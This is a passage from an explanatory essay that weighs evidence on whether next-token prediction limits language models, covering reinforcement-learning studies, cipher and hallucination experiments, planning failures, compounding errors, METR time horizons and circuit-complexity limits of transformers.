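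Yang found that much of the apparent benefit of training arose because the starting models ran out of tokens. Yang selected problems on which training had seemed to help when models had about 4,000 tokens. The trained models scored 0.68 on these problems, and the starting models scored 0.44. With 64,000 tokens, the starting models scored 0.80. The study is a single-author preprint, and its results may not apply to the biggest commercial systems because its largest model has 32 billion parameters.

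There is also evidence that reinforcement learning can add abilities. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) trained models to use a search tool. Some of their questions needed two searches in sequence, such as finding a film's director and then the director's nationality. With 64 attempts at each of 100 such questions, the base model solved 77 and the model trained with reinforcement learning solved 81. The trained model solved five questions that the base model missed and missed one that the base model solved, a difference that could easily be chance. The comparison with a model trained to imitate expert searches on the same practice questions is more convincing. The imitator solved only 73, including just one that the reinforcement learning model missed, and it missed nine that the reinforcement learning model solved.

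In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) tested a model whose training data they fully controlled. They pretrained a small transformer on chains of string rewriting, where a rule might let "dff" become "b". They then used reinforcement learning to train it to reduce long strings to one symbol, rewarding it only for ending with the right symbol in the required format. Ordinary solutions to the harder problems exceeded the 256-token limit, so the model needed shortcuts that combined several rewrites in one step. The pretraining text contained none of these shortcuts. On the two hardest levels, the base model solved no problems in 1,024 attempts, while the model trained with reinforcement learning solved some within 16 attempts.

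Abdulsalam and colleagues also trained the base model to predict its own successful solutions. This helped at first but then stalled. Some successful solutions contained invalid steps but happened to end at the right symbol, and the model learned to copy those steps too. Reinforcement learning also used the failures, making steps common in them less probable. Both methods used the same prompts and the same check on the final answer, so the difference came from replacing prediction with a comparison between successes and failures.

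Pretraining still mattered, because the model never reliably found the shortcuts when the pretraining text contained few long runs of reductions. Under Yang's measure, some of the improvement might also count as finishing in time, since the base model had no room for an ordinary solution. But it seems reasonable to call a set of valid, reusable shortcuts a new ability.

Part of the dispute is about what counts as a new ability. Wu and colleagues point out that softmax gives every token a probability above zero, so any base model could in principle write any solution. Whether an ability was already there therefore depends on how many attempts we allow. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning builds new chains of reasoning by improving steps that the base model could already do. Suppose a problem takes twenty steps and the model gets each one right half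 the time. It will solve the problem about once in a million attempts. If training raises its accuracy on each step to 95%, it will solve the problem 36% of the time. This improvement in the reliability of each step could look like a new ability to a researcher who measured only whether the model solved the problem.

*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) accepts that reinforcement learning can help create abilities, but attributes them to search, interaction or new information. This fits the evidence fairly well. Repeated sampling on mathematics problems seems mostly to make existing abilities more reliable, while there is some evidence of new abilities when a model must combine searches or find shorter methods.

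Neither side of the dispute supports the slogan's conclusion. If reinforcement learning adds little, a model trained only on next-token prediction could already solve 69% of those olympiad-style problems in 256 attempts. If it adds a lot, the model's abilities don't come only from prediction. Post-training still matters to users, who usually want a right answer on the first attempt, because it makes a large difference to first-attempt accuracy whichever side is right.

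### What a thing is for

Grzankowski and colleagues also base their Play-Doh argument on post-training. They hold that a thing's function is whatever its makers designed or refined it to do. By this standard, a model that developers have trained to answer questions is a question-answerer.

Grzankowski and colleagues think a model's function affects the standards to which we hold it. A model that sometimes answers 7 × 8 with 54 is working properly if its function is to predict what pupils write, but failing if its function is to answer questions. They add that it is hard to see how we could blame a mere predictor for biased answers.

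Their contrasting example, WD-40, suggests an objection. A model's function determines what should count as success, but only a test can show whether the model succeeds. WD-40 is, by their own account, good at lubricating, although that isn't its function. Likewise, a base model can solve mathematics problems, although that isn't its function. And a developer could train a model to give medical advice and end up with one that gives bad advice.

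### The model and the product around it

Anyone reporting a test also has to state which system it covers. Lin recommends that anyone describing a model's capabilities always specify the software around the model, the tools it can use, and the method for choosing tokens. A company can connect the same model to a search engine, a calculator, or a program that runs code. The surrounding software reads some of the model's output as commands, carries them out, and adds the results to the model's input for the next step.

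Letting a model search more than once can change what the system can do as well as how reliably it does it. If the model doesn't already know who directed a film, it can't look up the director's nationality with one search, because it needs the first result to write the second query. More attempts with a single search each won't help much, but allowing a second search in the same attempt will. The model's parameters can be the same in both cases.

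Piper and her critic seem to have judged different systems. She used Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding tool, to modify a video game. When the game crashed, Claude Code found the screenshot of the error on her computer and fixed the problem. Her critic used an Anthropic model through a different program, Aider, to add a major feature to a project, and found that it saved no time because of subtle bugs. Both reports could easily be accurate, since the tasks, the software and perhaps the models differed. We can therefore infer little from them about a fixed ability of "Claude".

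Lin also warns against thinking of post-training as a filter on top of an unchanged model. A company can put separate filters around a model, but fine-tuning and reinforcement learning change the same parameters that store its knowledge and skills, so the image of "layers on a predictor" is misleading in this respect.

### Predicting tokens in any order

Developers can also train a language model without the next-token objective. In one common kind of *diffusion language model*, the training program hides a random share of the tokens in a text, and the network gives probabilities for all the hidden tokens at once, using the visible text on both sides. To write text, the model starts with a row of blanks and fills in a few at each pass until none are left.

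This model doesn't predict the next token in either the output sense or the training sense, but its training has much in common with ordinary pretraining. It uses a cross-entropy loss on missing text, and the loss is lowest when the model gives the true probabilities for each blank. The difficulty still depends on what is missing. If only the last number in "8051 = 83 × 97" is hidden, the network can find it by division. If both factors are hidden, it has to factor 8051. Like the two small adders, a network could learn to fill in the blanks by looking up stored answers or by calculating.

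Hussain and colleagues word the usual objection broadly enough to cover both next-token and diffusion models, as the claim that training consists simply of predicting "the masked or next token". Anyone who thinks that next-token training rules out reasoning should say whether diffusion training does too. If it doesn't, the critic needs to explain why writing from left to right prevents reasoning. If it does, the order of prediction is irrelevant, and the critic needs to explain why filling in missing text can't teach a network to reason.

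## Weaknesses that the objective helps to predict

A critic of language models can argue that training them to predict text makes certain mistakes likely. This claim is more modest, and easier to test, than the claim that predicting text rules out reasoning. Researchers have used the training objective, or the fact that models generate one token at a time, to predict trouble with improbable answers, rare facts, planning and long outputs. All four arguments need further premises, and some of those premises have held up better than others.

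### Ciphers and probable sentences

Clark's nutcracker, a bird that buries thousands of seeds each year, has to find them months later. It does better on tests of spatial memory than the scrub jay, which depends much less on buried food. *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) similarly predicts what language models will do well or badly from the task they were trained to do. Because they were trained to predict internet text, they should do better on tasks that are common in that text and on questions whose right answer is a probable piece of text. The probability of the input should also matter, but less. These effects should appear even on tasks where probability is irrelevant.

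Their main example is the shift cipher, which moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. With a shift of 1, "cat" becomes "dbu". To decode a message, one moves each letter back by the same number of places. This method works for any shift and any message, so a person who can decode one message can decode them all.

Some shifts are more common online than others, though. People on internet forums use a shift of 13 to hide spoilers, Julius Caesar used a shift of 3, and writers who explain ciphers often choose a shift of 1. McCoy and colleagues asked GPT-4 to decode 100 sentences from a news site in each of the 25 possible shifts, told it which shift they had used, and included an example. GPT-4 decoded 82% of the sentences with a shift of 1, 76% with a shift of 3, and about half with a shift of 13. It decoded fewer than 3% with every other shift, including 2% with a shift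 of 2, which is no harder than a shift of 3.

To test the effect of the answer's probability, they kept the shift at 13 and changed the sentences. GPT-4 decoded 51% of the ordinary sentences, such as "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" It decoded only 13% of the improbable ones, such as "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?"

GPT-4 also made mistakes in which it replaced unlikely words with likelier ones. When a message ended in "a bridge of their owl", it wrote "own" instead of "owl". It turned a plan to collaborate with "otters" into one to collaborate with "others". It could hardly decode messages with a shift of 10, and sometimes wrote famous quotations instead, including the start of Hamlet's soliloquy.

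McCoy and colleagues explain these errors with Bayes' rule:

$$P(\text{output} \mid \text{input}) \propto P(\text{input} \mid \text{output}) \times P(\text{output}).$$

In a shift of 13, "own" is "bja" and "owl" is "bjy". A model that decoded perfectly would give "own" a probability of zero when it saw "bjy", however often people write either word. Suppose instead that the model has learned the cipher imperfectly, so that "bjy" favours "owl" by only nine to one. If "own" is a thousand times more probable than "owl" at the end of that sentence, the model will favour "own" by more than a hundred to one. The worse a model has learned a task, the more its answers depend on what people usually write. McCoy and colleagues claim only that the network's behaviour should resemble the result of this calculation, not that the network performs it.

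So the prediction needs two premises besides the objective. One is that some tasks and sentences are much more common in the data than others. The other is that training has left the model with an imperfect grasp of the task, since the effect would disappear if its grasp were perfect.

GPT-4 showed the same pattern on other tasks. The figure for counting comes from Ku and colleagues.

| Task | Common or probable version | GPT-4 | Rare or improbable version | GPT-4 |
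|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse a list of words | Answer is an ordinary sentence | 97% | Answer is a jumble | 53% |
| Decode Pig Latin | Answer is an ordinary sentence | 83% | Answer is a jumble | 28% |
| Form an acronym | From first letters | 76% | From second letters | 3% |
| Calculate a linear function | Multiply by 9/5, add 32 | 33% | Multiply by 7/5, add 31 | 0% |
| Sort words | Alphabetical order | 80% | Reverse alphabetical order | 32% |
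| Count letters in a list | Answer is 30 | 97% | Answer is 29 | 17% |

The common linear function converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, so web pages contain many worked examples of it.

The sorting test has a good control for the possibility that the rare versions are simply harder. In C4, a large public collection of web text, mentions of alphabetical order are about 150 times as common as mentions of reverse alphabetical order. For numbers, ascending and descending order are about equally common, and GPT-4 sorted numbers about equally well both ways (82% and 80%). If working backwards were the problem, descending order should have been harder too. The trouble also doesn't come from reading tokens instead of letters, since GPT-4 correctly spelled 99.9% of a thousand words that each formed a single token.

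The fit isn't perfect, because GPT-4 did better with shifts of 1 and 3 than with a shift of 13, which is by far the most common in C4. McCoy and colleagues suggest that OpenAI's training text may differ from C4. That is plausible, but Love complained about this sort of adjustment in computational-level theories.

### The same test on a reasoning model

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained with reinforcement learning to write a long chain of thought before answering. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) repeated some of the tests on a preview version of o1.

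With o1, the gap in accuracy between common and rare tasks almost closed. The model formed acronyms correctly from first letters 100% of the time and from second letters 99.9% of the time, compared with 3% for GPT-4 on second letters. But o1's accuracy still depended on the probability of the answer. On shift ciphers, it ranged from 47% for the least probable sentences to 92% for the most probable.

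Scores near 100% can hide a difference in difficulty, so McCoy and colleagues made two of the tasks harder. They gave o1 lists in which every word began with "i", so that it had to compare later letters. It did substantially better at alphabetical order than at the reverse. When they used less probable sentences, it did better with a shift of 13 than with a shift of 12. The length of its chain of thought also suggested a difference in difficulty. It used far more tokens for second-letter acronyms than for first-letter ones, although it got nearly all of both right.

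GPT-4 scored 3% on forming second-letter acronyms, but within about a year language models could form them. McCoy and colleagues had been careful to claim only that "for LLMs, X is harder than Y", not that LLMs can't do X. Most of these comparisons still held for o1 when the questions were hard enough.

The effect can persist even when a model describes the correct method. In *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025), GPT-4o, a 2024 model without o1's training in reasoning, tried to decode "udnler coptzh" with a shift of 3. It explained the method correctly but answered "ranker zlmqwe". The second word is right, but the first should have been "rakibo", which isn't a word. The model instead produced an English word that begins with the same two letters. With a shift of 12, its best score was 36% on natural text and 20% on random text.

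Newer models leave less room for such errors on short tasks. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026), which is mainly about how the presentation of choices affects AI agents, includes a letter-counting test of six models. They answered 80.3% of the questions correctly with reasoning turned off and 99.3% with it set high. Two Claude models got all 500 questions right in both settings. The test didn't compare common answers with rare ones, as the earlier experiments did. Letter counting is now too easy for some models to show whether they still favour probable answers, so testing for this would require tasks difficult enough to cause errors, as with o1.

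### Birthdays that appear once

A model that doesn't know someone's birthday will often give a date anyway. Researchers call such plausible but false statements *hallucinations*. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) proves that a model that matches its training text well must produce some of them. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives a more general proof, which connects writing true statements to the apparently easier task of recognising them.

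Imagine a pool of plausible statements, of which $V$ are true and a much larger number $E$ are false. A quiz shows one statement at a time and asks whether it is true. Half of the questions use true statements, drawn as often as they occur in the text, and half use false ones picked at random. Any language model can take this quiz if we let it answer "true" whenever its probability of writing the statement is above $1/E$. Kalai and colleagues prove that

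$$h \ge 2q - \frac{V}{E} - \delta,$$

where $h$ is the share of false statements in what the model writes and $q$ is the share of quiz questions it gets wrong. The last term, $\delta$, is the difference between the model and the training text in the total probability of statements above the threshold. Pretraining tends to make $\delta$ small, because a model could otherwise lower its loss just by shifting probability across the threshold.

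The proof is short. The model can make two kinds of mistake on the quiz:

- It accepts false statements. Each one has a probability above $1/E$, so if the model accepts a tenth of all the false statements, it must write them at least a tenth of the time.
- It rejects true statements. If these make up a tenth of the true text, the model must give about a tenth of its own probability to statements below the threshold. The true ones can take up only $V/E$ of that, because there are $V$ of them at most and each gets no more than $1/E$. The rest goes to falsehoods.

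Adding the two gives the bound.

Suppose the statements are possible birthdays for a person the model has never read about. One date is true and 364 are false. The model can do no better than give each date a probability of 1/365. This is below 1/364, so the model rejects every date and gets half the quiz wrong. By the formula, $h$ is at least 1 − 1/364, or about 99.7%. A model that guesses at random among 365 dates is also wrong about 99.7% of the time.

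We can use the training text to estimate how often such people come up. Suppose it contains 10,000 statements of people's birthdays, and 2,000 of them are about people whose birthday appears nowhere else in the text. If we removed one of the 10,000 at random, there would be a 20% chance that it was the only one about that person. So if someone asks about a birthday drawn from the same source, there is roughly a 20% chance (the Good–Turing estimate) that the model has never seen it. A model that always answers with a date will therefore be wrong on close to 20% of such questions, or more.

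This argument depends on much more than the objective. It also depends on the kind of fact, because birthdays follow no pattern that would let a model work out a missing one. If the facts were sums, the small adding network would get the missing ones right. The bound also assumes that the model follows its training text instead of abstaining.

A model that always replied "I don't know" would never hallucinate. It would be a poor predictor of text, because people seldom write that on web pages, so $\delta$ would be close to 1 and the formula would imply nothing. Kalai and colleagues therefore reject the view that hallucination is inevitable, pointing out that a program with a list of stored answers and a calculator could say "I don't know" to everything else. The hallucinations their formula predicts result from pretraining, and post-training could remove them.

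Kalai and colleagues argue that post-training often fails to do so because of how developers score models. Most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention, so a model that is 10% sure gains 0.1 points on average by guessing. They propose telling the model to answer only above a stated level of confidence, with a matching penalty for errors. If that level were 75%, a wrong answer would lose three points. A model that was 60% sure would then lose 0.6 points on average by answering, while one that was 80% sure would gain 0.2.

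In a post about the paper, OpenAI compared two of its 2025 models on SimpleQA, a test made up of short factual questions:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

The two models gave about the same number of right answers, but the one that abstained more made only about a third as many errors. It still couldn't answer most of the questions. Abstaining replaces a false answer with no answer, and the model needs another source, such as a search engine, to get the missing fact. The theory is therefore a better guide to which facts a model will lack than to how often it will state something false.

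### A maze with one difficult step

A person planning a route through a maze may work backwards from the exit. *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) examines whether training on the next token could prevent a network from learning to do this.

They used a *path-star graph*, in which several separate paths lead out from a central point. Every point has a number. The prompt lists the links between points in random order, then names the centre and a goal at the end of one path. The network has to write out the path from the centre to the goal. A small case with two paths might look like this:

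- **Links:** 9→22, 12→7, 31→4, 50→9, 12→50, 7→31.
- **Centre:** 12.
- **Goal:** 22.
- **Answer:** 12, 50, 9, 22.

The problem is easy to solve backwards, because only 9 leads to 22, only 50 leads to 9, and only 12 leads to 50. Solving it forwards means following each path to its end.

During pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, a network predicts each token of an answer with all the *correct* earlier tokens in its input, a method called *teacher forcing*. Here it makes most of the answer trivial to predict. Once the network has "12, 50" in its input, it only needs to find the link that starts with 50 and copy the other end. It can do the same to get from 9 to 22. These steps don't require the goal. Bachmann and Nagarajan name the shortcut after Clever Hans, a show horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to unintended cues from its trainer.

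The shortcut doesn't help with the first step, from 12 to 50, because two links start with 12. To choose between them, the network has to look ahead to the goal. But once it has learned to copy links, it already predicts the rest of the answer correctly, so it has to learn the whole backward search from one token. Getting only part of the search right doesn't improve its prediction of that token, because a search with one wrong step ends up at an arbitrary point. If the network could try ten operations at each of five steps, there would be 100,000 combinations, and only one would do better than chance. Bachmann and Nagarajan prove, under assumptions of this kind, that the time needed to find the right combination grows exponentially with the length of the path.

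They trained several networks on 200,000 graphs and tested them on new graphs of the same shape. The networks included GPT-2, which already had its usual pretraining, and Mamba, which isn't a transformer. All of them learned to reproduce the training answers perfectly. On new graphs, the networks found the right path about as often as they would by picking at random, which is half the time with two paths and a fifth of the time with five.

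To confirm the cause, they put a random first step in the network's input. The network nearly always followed the path from that step to its end, whether or not it led to the goal.

Two changes to the training helped. In one, the networks learned to write the answer backwards, as "22, 9, 50, 12". Every step is then a simple lookup, and even networks without any pretraining solved the task. In the other, the researchers replaced the correct earlier tokens with a meaningless symbol, so the network had to work out the whole path from the prompt. This was usually too hard, and the network couldn't even learn the training answers. But it succeeded on some of the easier graphs, and in one case that the researchers examined closely, it learned the end of the path first and worked back towards the start.

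The networks trained on reversed answers succeeded while still learning to predict the next token by teacher forcing, so the slogan alone does not explain the earlier failure. That failure came from combining teacher forcing with answers that put the hardest step first and left out the working. Bachmann and Nagarajan see no conflict with Malach's theorem, which assumes that the training text contains the intermediate steps. A model that writes a chain of thought can likewise trace the path backwards before it answers, if it has learned to. Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own outputs rather than on correct prefixes, and *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues, 2026) analyses mathematically how this can improve on prediction alone.

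Bachmann and Nagarajan suspect that the problem extends to writing stories. A novelist may choose a backstory because of the ending it makes possible. A network that reads the backstory first can predict the ending fairly easily, and so may never learn to plan a backstory with the ending in mind. They therefore expect contrived endings, but acknowledge that this is hard to test.

There is some evidence that language models can look ahead, at least by a few words. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), researchers at Anthropic examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhyming couplets. Before it began the second line, the network already represented possible rhymes such as "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed that representation, the model wrote a different line that ended in another rhyme. This is much less planning than a novel's plot requires. It may also be easier to learn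 than finding a route through a path-star graph, because anticipating the rhyme makes many words in the line slightly more predictable, whereas the graph offers no such gradual improvement.

### Errors that compound

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, has a more general objection, which he has presented in lectures. Each token a model writes has some chance of taking the answer off course. If that chance is $\epsilon$, and a single error ruins the answer, then the probability that an answer of $n$ tokens is right is

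$$(1 - \epsilon)^n.$$

With an error rate of 1% per token, the model's chance of making no errors is 37% over 100 tokens and 0.004% over 1,000. LeCun concludes that generating text one token at a time can't work for long answers, however much developers improve their models.

| Error rate per token | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 0.004% | Practically 0 |
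| 0.1% | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

The arithmetic is correct, but it doesn't set a maximum answer length, even if the argument's assumptions hold. Dividing the error rate by ten allows an answer about ten times as long with the same chance of success. The formula would limit models only if their error rate couldn't fall below some level, and the argument doesn't establish that.

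It also assumes that every token carries the same risk, independently of the others. Most tokens in an answer are routine, so a proof of 1,000 tokens might have only ten steps that could go wrong. A model that gets each of those steps right 99% of the time has about a 90% chance of completing the proof. Errors may also cluster. Suppose a model makes no errors on nine questions out of ten and many on the tenth, which covers a subject it hasn't learned. Its average error rate could be 1% per token, yet 90% of its answers would be flawless at any length. Clustering can also make an answer worse, as when a model makes a false assumption and bases later steps on it.

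The most doubtful assumption is that a model can't recover. Bachmann and Nagarajan point out that the formula compares the output with a single correct text, token by token, so any deviation is final. But a model can write "wait, that's wrong" and start the step again. Suppose that each token has a 1% chance of introducing an error and that, while an error stands, each further token has a 5% chance of correcting it. The share of the time that the answer is on course then settles at

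$$\frac{0.05}{0.01 + 0.05} \approx 83\%.$$

If the model can correct its mistakes, the chance that its output is correct is about 83% after 100 tokens and still 83% after 1,000 or 10,000, even with the same error rate per token as in LeCun's example. But the model has to notice its mistakes, and some can't be undone, such as deleting a file that has no copy.

Bachmann and Nagarajan also distinguish this argument from their own. LeCun's formula assumes that training has produced a good predictor, which then makes mistakes while generating text. A program that checked the output and made the model backtrack could recover the answer. In the path-star task, the predictor itself is bad. The network fails at the first step because it never learned a method for solving the task, and checking its output won't teach it one.

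Cao and Vempala's proof also bears on LeCun's conclusion, because their checker examines a run of $k$ tokens that the model itself generated, over which errors can build up. The network size needed to keep the checker's advantage small grows only polynomially with $k$. Under the proof's assumptions, therefore, generating one token at a time doesn't make exponential decay unavoidable.

### How long a task models can finish

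METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) put this *time horizon* at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. METR later found an error that had inflated recent values by up to 20%. By May 2026, its estimate for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview was at least 16 hours, about the longest its tasks can reliably measure.

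An agent that works on such a task may generate many thousands of tokens. If it generated 100,000 and any single error made it fail, it could make only about one error per 144,000 tokens to succeed half the time. Models probably aren't that accurate. They write code with mistakes in it, run the code, read the error messages and try again. The software around the model supplies the kind of correction that LeCun's formula leaves out.

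But success does fall as tasks get longer, perhaps much as the formula predicts. Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?*, found that METR's earlier results fit well with a constant chance of failure for each minute the task would take a human. An agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks would then complete a quarter of two-hour tasks. Ord suggests that long tasks consist of many smaller ones, and that failing any of them means failing the whole task. If his pattern holds for a model with a time horizon of 16 hours, that model would reach 99% reliability only on tasks of up to about 14 minutes. The 14-minute figure may matter more than the 16-hour one to someone deciding whether to leave an agent unsupervised.

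*Evaluating the Formal Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models through Chomsky Hierarchy* (2026) also reports that accuracy on formal problems dropped sharply in every model tested as the problems got larger. The number of tokens a model wrote did not predict its accuracy well. Qwen3-235B wrote some of the longest chains of thought and had mediocre accuracy, while OpenAI's o3 did much better with chains of moderate length. This suggests that the relevant $n$ is the number of difficult steps in the problem, and that a model can improve by getting more of those steps right.

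LeCun's argument is therefore a reasonable warning that small error rates add up, but it is wrong as a proof that models can't produce long, correct answers. METR's results are evidence against the proof, though the warning is still needed.

### Premises about data, training and testing

The more successful of these arguments depend on details that "it only predicts the next token" leaves out. Nobody could deduce from the objective alone that a shift of 3 would be easier for GPT-4 than a shift of 2. McCoy and colleagues had to count how often people use each shift. Kalai and colleagues needed to know how many facts appear only once in the training data, and they had to look at how developers score answers to explain why models keep guessing. The path-star result depends on the order in which the training answers list the points. LeCun's argument uses the fewest such details, and the evidence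 supports it least.

A critic who includes these details can say where a model is likely to fail, which is more useful than saying that it doesn't really think. A user might check the model's answer more carefully when a cipher uses an unusual shift or a date concerns an obscure person. A developer could add worked steps to the training text, or stop rewarding guesses, and then measure whether the errors become less common. If they do, that would also support the explanation.

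None of the four arguments identifies a task that a next-token predictor could never learn. McCoy and colleagues found that o1 decoded ordinary sentences with a shift of 12 about as well as with a shift of 13, even though GPT-4's score of 2% on a shift of 2 had looked like a missing ability. To show that a model can't do something at all, a critic would need a different kind of premise, such as a limit on how much calculation the network can do before producing a token.

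## What follows from the matrix arithmetic

Taken literally, the claim that a model is "only matrix multiplication" would imply a severe limit on what the network could calculate.

### What multiplication alone could do

Suppose a network did nothing but multiply. Its first layer multiplies the input vector $v$ by a matrix $A$, and its second layer multiplies the result by a matrix $B$. But

$$B(Av) = (BA)v,$$

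and $BA$ is a single matrix. If the first layer turns $x$ and $y$ into $x + y$ and $x - y$, and the second outputs $3(x + y) + (x - y)$, then the whole network computes $4x + 2y$. One layer with the weights 4 and 2 would do the same. A hundred layers would collapse in the same way, so making the network deeper would add nothing. Adding constants along the way wouldn't help either, because the output would still be a weighted sum plus a constant.

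Such a network can't compute "exclusive or", which Malach's linear predictors also couldn't compute in one step. If an output of the form $ax + by + c$ is right for the other three inputs, it must be $x + y$, which gives 2 instead of 0 when both bits are 1.

Real networks avoid the collapse by applying a non-linear function between the multiplications. A common one, $r(z)$, is simply the larger of $z$ and 0. With it, the formula

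$$r(x+y) - 2\,r(x+y-1)$$

gives the right answer for all four inputs:

| $x$ | $y$ | $r(x+y)$ | $r(x+y-1)$ | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Every layer of a transformer contains a step of this form. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, a survey of what such networks can compute, write it as

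$$W_2\, r(W_1 v + b_1) + b_2.$$

In the example, both rows of $W_1$ are (1, 1), $b_1$ is (0, −1), $W_2$ is the single row (1, −2), and $b_2$ is 0. Attention is also non-linear because it calculates its weights from the text instead of multiplying every text by the same numbers.

The slogan is nearly right as a count of operations. If a layer's vectors have 4,096 numbers and its middle stage has 16,384, this step takes about 134 million multiplications and applies $r$ only 16,384 times. But without the non-linear operations, the whole stack of layers could compute no more than a single matrix can.

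### Arithmetic can carry out any finite computation

Someone who uses the slogan could correctly reply that $r$ is arithmetic too, and that the machine still only does arithmetic, but very little follows from this.

For two bits, $r(x+y-1)$ is 1 only if both are 1, so it computes "and". The formula $1 - x$ computes "not". Engineers can build any function from a fixed number of bits to a fixed number of bits out of those two operations. Binary addition is a simple case. Let $s$ be the number of 1s in a column, counting the carry from the column to its right. Then

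$$\text{digit} = r(s) - 2r(s-1) + 2r(s-2), \qquad \text{carry} = r(s-1) - r(s-2).$$

To add 7 and 6, which are 111 and 110 in binary, we start on the right with $s = 1$, so we write 1 and carry 0. The next column has $s = 2$, so we write 0 and carry 1. The last column has $s = 3$, so we write 1 and carry 1. The result is 1101, or 13.

Arithmetic with one simple non-linearity can therefore do whatever a digital computer does with inputs up to a given size. A pocket calculator, a weather model and a chess engine all do only arithmetic, but only the weather model can forecast rain. Stockfish wins at chess using only arithmetic, so the fact that a language model does only arithmetic doesn't show that it can't plan.

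The argument would need the premise that no amount of arithmetic can do the task in question. That premise is false for any task that a computer program already does. One can still hold, as ephektikoi does, that no calculation amounts to thinking. But this is a claim about all computers, and the matrices in a language model add no support for it.

### A chip with every transistor in view

The arithmetic belongs to Marr's implementational level. A person could know far more about that level than the slogan contains and still not know the algorithm. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tested this on the MOS 6502, the processor used in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, in an early Atari games console. Another team had photographed the bare silicon and worked out how all 3,510 transistors were connected. Jonas and Kording used a simulation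 based on that wiring, which gave them the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire while the simulated chip started up Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. They then analysed the chip with standard neuroscience methods.

"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" describes an experiment that removed each transistor in a simulated chip in turn and checked whether three games still started. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any one of 1,560 stopped all three games. The other 385 each stopped some games but not others when removed. None of these transistors is specific to one game. Each helps with some simple operation, such as adding two bits, that any game can use. A researcher who found cells with the same pattern of effects in a brain might wrongly conclude that some of them were specific to Donkey Kong.

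The recordings were misleading in a similar way. Some transistors' activity depended strongly on the brightness of the last pixel drawn, although they had no direct role in setting it. An analysis of all 3,510 transistors at once correctly identified the chip's clock and the signal that switches between reading and writing memory, but this explained little about how the chip processes information.

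Electrical engineering students learn a much better explanation, a hierarchy that none of the methods recovered. The chip fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, carries it out (perhaps by adding the numbers in two registers) and moves on to the next. Adders do the addition, and they are made of logic gates, which are made of transistors.

Jonas and Kording had plenty of data, but a game uses many of the chip's functions at once, so damage to one part is hard to interpret. They suggest that removing transistors would have been more informative if the chip had been repeating a single mathematical operation. Nanda and colleagues had that advantage because their network only added modulo 113. Jonas and Kording also lacked a hypothesis. Someone who already understood binary numbers might be able to look for an adder and find it, but the recordings gave no reason to look for one.

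Jonas and Kording used classic methods and hoped that people would develop better ones, so their study doesn't prove that it's impossible to work out the algorithm from the hardware. But they had the complete wiring diagram and complete recordings. Someone who knows only that a language model multiplies matrices knows what kind of component it has, and is in a much worse position to say what it can't do.

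### What a fixed number of layers rules out

Mathematicians can prove limits on a network if they know its architecture as well as its arithmetic. *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022) assumes that the number of layers is fixed and that the numbers inside the network have limited precision. The number of bits in each number may grow only with the logarithm of the input's length, so a text of a million tokens would need about 20 bits per number, or a small multiple of that. This is enough to record a position in the text but not to pack the whole text into one number. Earlier proofs that transformers can compute anything a computer can had assumed unlimited precision.

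Merrill and Sabharwal compare the transformer to a circuit of *threshold gates*. A threshold gate takes any number of bits and outputs 1 if at least a set number of them are 1. The *depth* of a circuit is the number of gates on the longest route from an input to the output. The class *TC⁰* contains the problems that threshold circuits can solve under two conditions:

- The depth stays the same however long the input gets.
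- The number of gates grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length.

The theorem is that a transformer of this type can solve only problems in TC⁰ when it answers immediately after its input. Kolaitis and Sengupta explain that proofs of such results replace each part of the network with a small circuit. Attention averages information from all the tokens, which requires threshold gates but only a fixed depth of them. An 80-layer model has the same number of layers whether the prompt is ten tokens or a million, so the depth of the whole circuit is fixed too.

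Merrill and Sabharwal connect the limit to parallelism, which makes transformers quick to train. The network processes all the tokens of a text in parallel, so its computation has only as many successive steps as the network has layers. They speculate that any architecture this parallel would have similar limits.

If TC⁰ is as small as most researchers believe, the theorem implies that a transformer that answers at once cannot solve every system of linear equations, or decide for every grammar and sentence whether the grammar allows the sentence. But nobody has proved that TC⁰ is that small. Kolaitis and Sengupta note that it might even equal P, the class of problems that a computer can solve in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. In that case, the theorem would not rule out these tasks.

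### Following the balls

The standard example of a task probably outside TC⁰ is a version of the shell game. Five cups hold the balls A to E, and someone repeatedly swaps the contents of two cups.

| Swap | Balls in cups 1 to 5 |
|---|---|
| Start | A B C D E |
| Cups 1 and 2 | B A C D E |
| Cups 2 and 3 | B C A D E |
| Cups 1 and 5 | E C A D B |
| Cups 3 and 4 | E C D A B |
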